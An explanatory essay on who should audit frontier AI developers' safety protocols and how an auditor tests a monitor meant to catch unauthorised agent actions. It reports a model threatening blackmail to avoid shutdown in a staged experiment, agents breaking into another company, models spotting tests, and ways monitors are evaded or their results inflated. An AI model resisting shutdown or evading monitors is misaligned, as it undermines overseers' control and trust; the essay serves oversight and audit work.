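# Independent auditing of AI safety protocols: who should oversee them, and what auditors need to know

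## What is an audit of AI safety protocols, and why not trust the company's own checks?

An audit of AI safety protocols examines whether a company keeps its AI systems as safe as it claims. The auditor compares the company's claims and practices with evidence and a stated standard, then reports a conclusion that other people can use. The companies at issue are frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose general-purpose AI systems are among the most capable of the day. A safety protocol is any rule, test, safeguard or procedure that a developer says keeps a risk from its systems acceptable. Developers write their own protocols, and they mostly also do their own checks of whether they follow the protocols and whether the protocols work.

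The question of who should check AI safety protocols drew wide public attention in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Outside investigators later examined the attack, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions afterwards. By the end of September, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of six technology companies had signed the voluntary White House Accord, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

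### What the protocols consist of

The most visible part is a published framework, in which a developer names the capability levels that would make a system dangerous and commits to safeguards at each. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds. OpenAI rates a system High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It rates a system Critical if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the system. Frameworks like this began as voluntary documents, but legislators have since built on them in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

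Developers test their systems before release to measure whether they cross a safety threshold. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a version of the model that would answer any request, including harmful ones, and had them work through their own biological scenarios from start to finish. The experts then scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents the exercise as a check on the company's own claims about how much the model could help novices.

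Filters and monitors operate once the public can use a system. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping "classifier guards" against chemical and biological weapons work, which are separate AI models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. Anthropic (2026) also keeps plans from October 2024 on its policy page and describes them as non-binding. In those plans, some classifiers score an answer while the main model is still producing it. Others check the text afterwards, and a cheap model can do the first pass and send anything suspicious to a more capable one.

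The same plans cover the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any filter. Anthropic aimed for no employee to have standing, highly privileged access to them. Anyone who needed the weights would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get approval, and the access would be temporary.

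Finally, some rules cover models used inside the company, which may be in use long before customers see them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an August statement, describes a monitoring system for models that use tools in training and testing. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and send possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

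### Evaluation, inspection, certification and audit

Suppose a developer claims that a monitor stops its AI agents from taking unauthorised actions. There are several ways to check this claim, and people in the field use the terms for them rather loosely.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a safeguard prevents it from doing. To test a monitor, for example, engineers might plant a hundred unauthorised actions in AI agents' logs and count how many it flags. If it flags 95, they still do not know whether that is enough, or whether the monitor is running on the agents that need monitoring.

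Inspection means examining a system in place. An inspector would check that the monitor is switched on and that its alerts reach someone on duty. The practice is much older than computing. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, trace one line of it to a steam boiler that exploded at a German brewery in 1865, with a fault that a qualified technician could have spotted. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV, whose work now ranges from cars to medical devices.

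Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, so it requires a standard to measure against, and these are badly lacking in AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that even capability tests lack technical standards, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare.

An audit can draw on all of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An auditor of the monitor would want the engineers' result of 95 out of 100, and would also ask who chose the hundred. She would compare the list of all agent runs with the list of runs the monitor covers,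 read old alerts and check how staff responded, and ask who can switch the monitor off. In her report, she would give a conclusion about the claim and indicate how much confidence that conclusion deserves (its assurance level).

The developer may give the auditor a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for the monitor might argue that the agents are safe enough to work on the company's own code because they can act only through tools that the monitor records, the monitor flags nearly every unauthorised action, and staff can stop an agent before it does serious damage. Each premise can fail while the others hold, so listing them separately helps the auditor focus on the weakest. Laying out the argument also exposes bad inferences. The Frontier Model Forum warns reviewers about a common one, which is to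 treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence. For example, a month without alerts may mean that the agents took no unauthorised actions, or that the monitor missed them.

Who does the checking also matters. In a first-party check, the developer checks itself. In a second-party check, someone who does business with the developer does it, such as a bank that wants to test the monitor before giving the agents access to its accounts. A third party is neither the developer nor a customer, and ideally has no stake in the result. In practice, the term is used more broadly. The Frontier Model Forum counts outsiders who provide extra testing capacity during busy periods as third-party assessors, though their work is closer to a contractor's. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems, though a competitor is an unusual kind of outsider. So "third party" means only that the checker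 is outside the company. Whether the checker is also independent, meaning free from ties of ownership, payment, career or access that could bias the findings, has to be shown separately.

### The argument against self-checking

The first problem with a developer checking its own safety protocols is that outsiders know less than it does. The developer knows which runs its monitor covers, how its engineers picked the test actions, and which results they left out of the report. Everyone else knows only what the developer chooses to tell them. For example, OpenAI disclosed in August that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. Someone who had heard only that OpenAI monitored its agents would have been correctly informed but could not have guessed where the gaps were.

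This matters more because the developer gains from a favourable answer. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest: the company that decides whether a system is too risky to release is also competing on speed and market position, and its safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Monitoring also takes resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. A company saves that computing power on every run it decides it need not monitor, and every pause after an alert delays research. The company's own leaders weigh these trade-offs. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, normally determine whether a risk assessment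 is adequate.

Internal checks can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. People in close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away, which psychologists call groupthink, and a sincere team can convince itself that a weak safety case is sound. A company could also cheat deliberately. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions only while the tests ran. An AI developer could similarly tune its monitor to the test actions, and an internal checker who answers to the same management is a poor defence against that.

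The developer also writes the standard. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years, as saying that companies "kind of write their own rules." Anthropic was fairly candid about how this works in practice when it reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024. It reported that one round of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The delay was trivial, but the missing techniques were not obviously so, since a test that fails to draw out an ability makes the model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. It may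 well have been right on both counts, but the same company found the breach, judged how serious it was and changed the rule, and a reader of its account cannot tell whether a judge with less at stake would have agreed.

### The developers' reply

Companies' own checks still have value, because the people who build these systems know them best. The Frontier Model Forum cites this knowledge in arguing that outside assessments can complement internal teams' work but not replace it. For example, before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone may download, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could become if a malicious user retrained it. Its staff did the retraining and asked outsiders only to review the methods and results, reasoning that few organisations beyond the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise for such an experiment. OpenAI says the reviewers' comments led to changes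 in the retraining process, so the outsiders were useful even though they could not have run the test.

Internal audit, in which some of a company's staff check the work of others, is useful for similar reasons. An internal auditor is there all year, can read the monitor's alerts on the day they arrive, and may hear things from colleagues that nobody would tell an outsider. Anthropic found the lapses in its tests through its own review. Outside testing also carries risks, because testers often work with models whose safeguards the developer has lowered. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that model activity at two of its outside testing partners had gone beyond the intended boundaries of the test.

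So insiders should build the safeguards and run most of the tests, but others need not take the results on trust, since knowing a system well doesn't make someone a credible witness about it. Brundage and colleagues, too, say that auditing complements internal safety work. The disagreement is about who decides when outsiders come in and what they may question. The Frontier Model Forum leaves timing and depth to the developer. Anthropic commits to a third-party review roughly once a year, but the review covers whether it followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer on those terms could confirm that a developer had held every scheduled meeting about its monitor without learning whether the monitor works.

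### Why publishing more does not settle it

Developers could publish more of their evidence for anyone to check. NPR found that system cards, the reports that accompany new models, often give little detail on how the developer arrived at its results. But auditors would still be needed, because more openness would not remove two obstacles.

Some of the evidence is rightly confidential. Anthropic lists legal obligations, trade secrets, personal privacy and public safety among its reasons for blacking out parts of its risk reports. One can suspect companies of stretching these grounds, but the grounds are real. A full description of the monitor, with the actions it tends to miss, would be a manual for getting past it. Anthropic's policy even provides for a "significantly redacted" report, whose public readers "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". The policy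 then requires an outside review, though only if the report covers models that have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, a threshold that the company itself applies. (The trust that helps to oversee Anthropic can ask for a review in other cases.)

The other obstacle is that much of the evidence is hard to interpret without expertise. Suppose the developer of the monitor described earlier reports that it catches 95% of unauthorised actions and raises a false alarm on only 1% of harmless ones. If the agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are unauthorised, the monitor will catch nine or ten of those and raise about 10,000 false alarms. At 30 minutes each, clearing the false alarms would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people on eight-hour shifts. In practice, staff would start to ignore alerts or raise the threshold for sending one, and in either case the 95%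 figure would no longer describe what happens. The claim that the monitor *stops* unauthorised actions could therefore be false even if both published figures were accurate.

Tests of dangerous knowledge need the same care. A high score on questions about pathogens might mean that a model can help make a weapon, or only that it knows microbiology well, and the Frontier Model Forum lists this distinction among the things a competent reviewer has to examine. Some readers outside the companies can do that, and fuller publication would help them, but they would still be relying on the developer's own figures. Someone has to see the logs to check whether the false-alarm rate really is 1%, or whether the million actions include those of every agent.

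## Who could do the overseeing, and what is the case for each?

The people who review the logs could work for a private auditing firm, the state or the developer itself. Some argue that elected officials, rather than any of these reviewers, should have the final say over what a developer may do. All four positions have informed defenders, though several of those defenders would gain work or authority if their position were adopted.

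### Private auditors under state supervision

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations, both for-profit and non-profit, to carry out audits under state supervision. One reason is that governments would find the work hard to do themselves. Frontier AI systems change quickly, and an auditor needs specialists who understand the newest ones and can study confidential details of models and company procedures over long periods. Most governments struggle to adapt when developers change how they build models, and to hire and keep enough of these specialists. Pay is one likely reason for the shortage. At the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies in the field, everyone below the senior leadership earns at most £145,000 a year. Many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers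 lurking in AI* (2026). There may not be enough people willing to do that to staff a full auditing regime.

However, they call unsupervised private auditing inadequate. In their scheme, the state sets minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, accredits or supervises auditing organisations, and penalises negligent or misleading audits. Financial auditing already works roughly this way, with accounting firms examining companies' books and public authorities writing and enforcing the rules. State supervision protects quality, since an auditor who faces no penalty can sell a clean report cheaply. It also brings democratic accountability by putting private firms, which have no mandate from the people a wrong report would harm, under a government that answers to voters.

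Their other argument is that having government do all the auditing would concentrate power. Governments will regulate AI, enforce the rules and make national security policy about it in any case. A government that also did all the auditing would control much of what outsiders know about the safety of these systems. It could suppress an inconvenient finding or target a developer it disliked, and few people would be able to contradict it. Private auditors would make both abuses harder, because their incentives and blind spots differ from the government's.

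The weak point of this scheme is the regulator who accredits the auditors. The regulator has to tell a thorough test from a superficial one, which takes some of the same expertise that governments supposedly cannot hire. Reviewing ten audits takes fewer specialists than carrying them out, so the scheme eases the shortage but doesn't remove it. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) concede that a related scheme of their own has the same weakness, and they cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning. The US aviation regulator relied heavily on the manufacturer to certify its own systems and had far too little money to oversee the work, as government inspectors had reported repeatedly before the crashes.

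Frontier AI has private evaluators but still largely lacks the public supervisor that the proposal calls for. Developers take part voluntarily, and evaluators depend on their goodwill for access and sometimes for income. Staff from METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, and from UL Solutions, a product-testing company, helped write the proposal. All three organizations could expect more work if governments adopted it.

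### A government body with its own technical staff

Rishi Sunak, who created the UK institute as prime minister in 2023, told The New York Times that checking AI companies was "the job of democratic institutions". A public body also has practical advantages. It has nothing to sell to developers, its staff can hold security clearances, and legislators can give it a right to inspect. It can also investigate risks that no client would pay anyone to investigate.

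Britain has gone furthest in building one. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to public supercomputers, though in May The New York Times put its whole workforce at roughly 100. Its leaders have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The October 2026 budget added £120 million for the institute, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, and £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The institute tests leading models before and after release, and has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every model it has tested. This is fairly strong evidence that a government can hire at least about a hundred people with the right skills.

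The institute has no regulatory power, though. It cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone, and its access depends on voluntary agreements with developers. It describes this access as privileged, but The New York Times found that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how developers train their top models.

Voluntary access proved fragile in September 2026, when reports emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. That month the institute wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology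 had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reports in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 to reflect a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times its staff, which suggests CAISI employs a few dozen people. They include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to them.

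A bill before the House of Representatives would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* also quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, on how hard it is to recruit testers who could easily earn more at a company. Kratsios, who oversees the effort, therefore shares the worry about hiring that leads Brundage and colleagues to prefer private auditors.

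CAISI's recent history also supports their worry about power. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer reports that observers attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By November it still had no permanent leader, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Even if a government body is independent of developers, it still depends on politicians, and this seems to be its main weakness. If it displeases the government, it can lose its director, its budget and its right to publish, whereas a private auditor that displeases a client loses that client.

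### What other industries do

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, tried to settle the choice between public and private auditors by looking at nine existing auditing regimes. Eight were American, and the ninth was the European Union's regime for large online platforms. The nine included aircraft certification, the approval of medical software and radio devices, the auditing of company accounts, and cybersecurity at nuclear power plants.

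For each industry, they asked how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could suffer, how costly it is to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the necessary information is. They called these four factors together "criticality". They also looked at how few companies dominate the market, how rare the auditors' skills are and how much attention the public pays. The measures were rough. For example, they estimated the rarity of skills from specialists' salaries and public attention from Google News results. They scored each measure 1, 2 or 3 and averaged the scores. Then they compared the results with how much public bodies took part in each of the three stages of an audit, which are developing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it.

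Public bodies did more where the scores were higher. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 and aviation 2.43, and in both the authorities are heavily involved. Company accounts and radio devices averaged 1.43, and there private parties do most of the work. Stein and colleagues derived a three-step procedure from this pattern:

1. Ask whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body should do it, or an auditor whom a public body appoints.
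2. If it is not, ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could build them. A large volume of routine audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit those needs.

When they applied the procedure to AI, they divided the work between public and private auditors. Public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need access to some of a system's internals (gray-box) or all of them, including the weights (white-box). A private market under public oversight could audit a developer's governance and most of its security. It could also run black-box tests, in which the auditor sees only the system's inputs and outputs. The appointed auditors in the first step also combine public and private roles, since they may be private specialists chosen by the state rather than by the developer.

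Stein and colleagues also estimated how many people the state would need, by scaling the auditing staff of other US regulators to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion. The estimate was 100 to 200 people based on medical device regulation, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. They concluded that the US or the EU might need hundreds. Britain's institute would be at the bottom of that range, and CAISI is well below it. The method implies that the numbers should grow with the industry, although they admit that an industry's size is a poor guide to how many audits it needs.

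Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they describe who audits what without measuring whether the audits work, and they claim no causal link. The heavy public role in aviation did not prevent the oversight failures at Boeing. Their score for AI is also uncertain, and they could only give it as a range from 1.7 to 2.86. The bottom of that range is not far above the score for company accounts, and the top is above the score for nuclear cybersecurity. People who disagree about how remote catastrophic risks from AI are could therefore follow the same three steps and appoint different auditors. The case for treating different kinds of audit differently is stronger, because testing a model's ability to help make a weapon is more sensitive than checking committee minutes on almost any view of the risks.

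### Developers who invite outsiders on their own terms

Developers already oversee themselves, and call in outsiders when and how they choose. Speed is a large part of the case for keeping this arrangement. A developer's own staff can start immediately, and may be able to fix a fault in a monitor within a day of finding it, before an outside auditor would have finished signing a confidentiality agreement.

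Secrecy is another argument for leaving oversight to developers, because each additional person who sees a model's weights, or the prompts that defeat its filters, could leak them. Stein and colleagues note that the results of adversarial tests can show people how to misuse a model. Developers' defenders also argue that compulsory checks hinder innovation because they take time and money, and that a rule written for this year's models may be useless for next year's. Developers pioneered many current safety techniques, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, and a regulator might have prescribed something worse.

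The US administration's version of the case puts innovation first, with the government supplying common standards and companies assessing themselves against them. Its White House Accord relies on voluntary pledges. In January, Kratsios told a House hearing that American companies would need "regulatory clarity and certainty" to keep leading the world. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports that he defended an executive order telling federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws, partly by arguing that startups should not have to comply with many different states' rules. MeriTalk reports that he wants CAISI to concentrate on standards, which he expects to help AI spread through many industries.

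Kratsios's argument is a good one against fifty sets of rules, but a single federal requirement for outside audits would meet it just as well. The appeal to secrecy is also weaker than it looks. Stein and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise: because the information is so sensitive, public bodies should handle it, with security clearances. As for innovation, people often add that the US cannot afford to regulate because China won't. Hadfield and Clark call this a caricature, since China has binding rules for generative AI, with detailed technical tests to go with them. (They also mention critics who think those rules give the Chinese public little real protection.)

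The argument about speed supports only having developers run the tests themselves. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders who get confidential access currently tend to work under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A careless developer can invite no outsiders and avoid an expense that its more careful competitors have taken on, so a voluntary scheme is likely to miss the companies that most need checking.

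### Elected and appointed officials

Suppose all the experts agree that a new model would raise the yearly chance of a serious attack on a country's hospitals from 1% to 2%, but would also help researchers find treatments that save several hundred lives a year. Their expertise can't settle whether the developer should release it, because that is a choice between different people's lives and interests. A specialist in attacking AI models has no more right to make that choice than a nurse or a patient has. In a democracy, the people who bear such a risk can claim the right to decide on it, or at least to choose and dismiss those who do.

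Hadfield and Clark develop this argument most fully. They say that current AI governance suffers from a "democratic deficit", because governments leave political choices to industry and to private standards bodies. This need not matter when everyone agrees on a standard's goal, as they did in 1836 when the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards to stop steam boilers exploding on riverboats. But people disagree deeply about what counts as unfair treatment, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published a document on bias in AI systems that includes statistical measures of it. Elsewhere in the economy, legislators, judges and juries decide that question. Most of the experts who write ISO's standards work for companies that will adopt them, and the public has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen ISO standards.

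In 2026 the US administration intervened directly, imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the decision on Mythos and Fable came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its results apparently had little effect. This comes close to policymaker-only oversight, in which officials have neither technical staff nor independent auditors to test what they are told, although here the government had technical staff and made little use of them.

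Officials who have the authority to accept a risk still need to know how large it is. In the hospital example, officials who cannot check the 1% and 2% figures depend on the developer or on whoever they meet next. The democratic argument also assumes that voters can judge the decision afterwards, which they can hardly do while the government keeps its own assessments unpublished. So the argument strongly supports letting officials set the limits, but does little to justify going without the tests.

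### Regulatory markets

Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins academic, and Clark, a member of Anthropic's staff, propose a "regulatory market" in which governments set the goals of regulation and private firms choose the methods. An early version of the proposal appeared in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

In such a market, the government first sets an outcome, which may be a principle or a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve the outcome, and requires every company in the field to buy the services of one of them. These regulators have a wider role than auditors, because they write requirements, monitor the company and, with the government's authorisation, can collect fines. Companies may switch between regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how much safety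 they provide, because the government sets that and can suspend or revoke their licences.

The competition is meant to draw money and talent into inventing better ways to test and control AI. Hadfield and Clark doubt that civil servants would ever have the incentives to do this. Developers invest in such tools, but they direct that investment toward corporate goals.

Their most detailed example concerns biological weapons. A government would announce a date by which every frontier AI developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. An expert group would decide which firms deserve a licence by asking whether their work justifies high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks could not make a model significantly more useful to terrorists who want to produce certain toxins. The group would re-examine the firms often at first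 and make its criteria more specific as it learned.

A government can judge the regulator of self-driving cars by counting accidents, but it cannot wait for biological attacks to happen before judging whether the safeguards against them work. The expert group would have to work out from the firms' methods whether "high confidence" was justified, and the government would need much the same experts for that as for supervising auditors. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model reduces the government's need for such experts but does not eliminate it.

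Proponents of regulatory markets also warn that competition is hard to sustain where only two or three companies build a given kind of AI. They hope a government could oversee five or ten private regulators instead of, say, a thousand companies, which makes sense for banks or hiring software. But Stein and colleagues assumed just six developers of advanced AI in their calculations, and with so few, regulators might outnumber companies. A private regulator with only one or two possible customers would also be under great pressure to please them, and the scheme would then depend on the government's willingness to revoke licences. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for the many companies that use AI than for the few that build the most capable systems.

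### Who judges the protocol, and who accepts the risk

Even if no government ever creates such a market, the proposal separates two questions that people often merge in this debate: whether a safety protocol works, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The monitor in the earlier example flags 95 of every 100 unauthorised actions. Whether that figure holds up in practice is a technical question. A competent person with access to the logs can answer it, and another can show if the answer is wrong. A better test can't settle whether it is tolerable to miss the other five, because that depends on what the agents could damage, who would be hurt, what everyone gets in return and whether the people at risk had any say.

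Many arguments about overseers confuse who should do the testing with who should decide how safe is safe enough. Governments struggle to hire specialists, which is a reason to let private auditors do the testing, but not to let them set the limits. The principle that voters should control the risks they run is a reason for elected officials to set the limits, though those officials may lack the skill to interpret a log. Developers currently do most of both tasks, but one can consistently want private auditors or a state institute to do the testing and a legislature to set the limits.

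The two tasks cannot be fully separated. An auditor who calls a monitor "effective" has already chosen a threshold, and one who tests for biological harm before financial harm has ranked the harms. Auditors can limit this by reporting the miss rate, the test conditions and the damage a miss could do, and letting someone with the authority decide whether the result is acceptable. Officials have to set a limit that someone can test, such as "no more than one missed action in 1,000, on tests the developer has not seen", because "safe" is too vague. China's technical standard for generative AI, which Hadfield and Clark describe, has limits of this form. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. An engineer can check both figures without deciding which questions a model should refuse.

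## What must an auditor understand to test a safety protocol?

The hard part of checking a safeguard against a numerical limit is deciding what to count. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has improved its monitor and now claims that it catches at least 99% of unauthorised actions by its AI agents. An auditor has a few weeks in the developer's offices, can read the logs and may run her own tests.

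### From a claim to a test

The auditor first needs a definition of an unauthorised action. An agent that copies the model's weights to an outside server is an easy case. A harder case is when an engineer asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent finds a colleague's password in a file and uses it to open a database it needs. Nobody allowed this, and perhaps no written rule forbids it. If the developer counts only breaches of written rules, the monitor can miss such actions without lowering its score. The auditor also has to decide what counts as catching an action. An alert that stops a data transfer is much more useful than one that arrives after the transfer is complete, and neither is useful if nobody reads it.

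Next she decides which cases matter. If 990 of every 1,000 unauthorised actions were trivial, such as saving a file in the wrong folder, and the other ten were attempts to copy the weights, a monitor could meet the 99% claim while missing all ten. She therefore tests the serious actions separately. Identifying them takes security knowledge, because a small change to a permissions file may look harmless to someone who has never broken into a network.

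The auditor also has to confirm that the developer tested the same monitor that it uses on the live system. A monitor has instructions, a threshold for raising an alert and a list of the agent runs it reads. Engineers may have tested it at a sensitive threshold, then raised the threshold when staff complained about false alarms. The auditor would compare the settings in the test records with those on the live system. She could also slip a harmless test action into a live run and see whether anyone calls about it.

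She stages test cases only after this. She can't just look for misses in the real logs, because they are too rare. In the earlier example, the agents took a million actions a day, and ten were unauthorised. Even if the monitor missed all ten, a random sample of 1,000 actions would have only about a 1% chance of including one.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes two ways to show that a test would catch a misbehaving model. Researchers can check whether the model can fool the test, or they can plant known misbehaviour in similar models and see whether the test finds it. An auditor can use both methods on a monitor. She can plant bad actions and count how many the monitor catches, and she can have an agent try to evade the monitor to see how it might fail against a capable opponent. Redwood argues that neither kind of evidence yet strongly supports developers' assessments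 of their models, so an auditor should not assume that a developer has already validated its tests well.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the monitor misses a share *p* of all unauthorised actions. If the trials are independent, the chance that it catches every one of *n* staged actions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When that chance is below 5%, a run without misses would be surprising, and the auditor can reject that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The highest miss rate that she can't reject after a clean run is therefore:

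*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 trials, this gives an upper bound of 2.95%. A perfect score on 100 staged actions therefore supports a claim that the monitor catches about 97%, but not that it catches 99%. A monitor that missed 2% would still get a perfect score about 13% of the time. To push the upper bound below 1%, the auditor needs 299 trials without a miss, or 473 trials with only one. A stricter limit of one missed action in 1,000 would take 2,995 trials without a miss.

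These figures hold only if the auditor fixes the number of trials in advance and counts all of them. Suppose a monitor misses exactly 1% of the time, and its developer tests it in batches of 100 trials. Each batch has a 37% chance of containing no misses. After three batches, the developer has a 75% chance of at least one perfect score, which it could report without mentioning the other batches.

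The trials also have to be independent. If the auditor stages the same upload 299 times and changes only the file name, the monitor will probably catch all of the uploads or none, so she will learn little more than she would from one trial.

### Staged cases and real ones

Even 299 different trials support the claim only for the kind of action the auditor staged. Suppose all her staged agents type their commands openly, and the monitor catches every one. Suppose also that in real use, one unauthorised action in ten is hidden inside a longer script, and the monitor misses half of those but catches all the others. Its true miss rate is then 5%, and staging another 10,000 open commands would not reveal it.

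The AI Security Institute used questions written by people to test whether 17 text models and six speech models would admit to being AI. When asked directly, the text models did so between 8% and 92% of the time. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in answers, and the choice of model only 10–18%, so results from a handful of standard questions would have depended more on the wording than on the model. This study tested honesty, not monitoring, but a monitor also has to recognise the same behaviour in many forms. The auditor would do better to collect test cases from past incidents, from near misses in the logs and from specialists who have seen how the monitor works and want to beat it.

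Someone who had only the company's documents could do part of this. If the developer reported a perfect score on 100 staged actions as proof of its 99% claim, any reader who knew the formula could object. But the reader could not find out whether there had been other batches, what the staged agents did, or whether the monitor still had the same settings. Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. A careful reader therefore usually has little basis for accepting even a well-argued claim.

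### Bringing out what a model can do

A model can also look safe because the tester didn't try hard enough. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Testers improve the instructions, supply tools such as a command line, train the model further on similar tasks or let it try again. Repeated attempts matter because a real attacker is unlikely to stop after one. A model that breaks into a system on one attempt in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

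In the monitor audit, elicitation means getting the staged agents to evade the monitor as well as they can. The auditor might describe the monitor to them, show them which earlier attempts it caught, and let them practise. If the agents make only weak attempts, a perfect score for the monitor is little evidence that it would catch stronger ones.

But testers can also push a model so hard that people misread the result. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails. The emails showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off milder options one by one, for example by adding that the chief executive was on a plane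 and unreachable. The experiment showed what the model could do when it had few other options, but most coverage failed to mention how hard the researchers had worked to remove them.

That July, the AI Security Institute criticised many experiments of this type for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. A control for the blackmail experiment might use the same emails without the planned shutdown. If the model threatened the man just as often, an attempt to avoid shutdown would be a poor explanation. The researchers replied that extreme examples help to identify real dangers. This is a fair defence as long as nobody uses the examples to estimate how often the danger occurs. An auditor who reports a miss rate has to say whether she measured it on ordinary agents or on agents that she coached to escape.

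### Models that recognise a test

Elicitation assumes that a model under test behaves as it would elsewhere. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and this evaluation awareness may change what they do. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study by Apollo Research and MATS, a research training programme. The researchers used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, ranging from simple chats to long tasks with tools, and found leading models surprisingly good at identifying the tests. Staged scenarios often contain clues, such as a suspiciously convenient tool or a reply that no real user would write.

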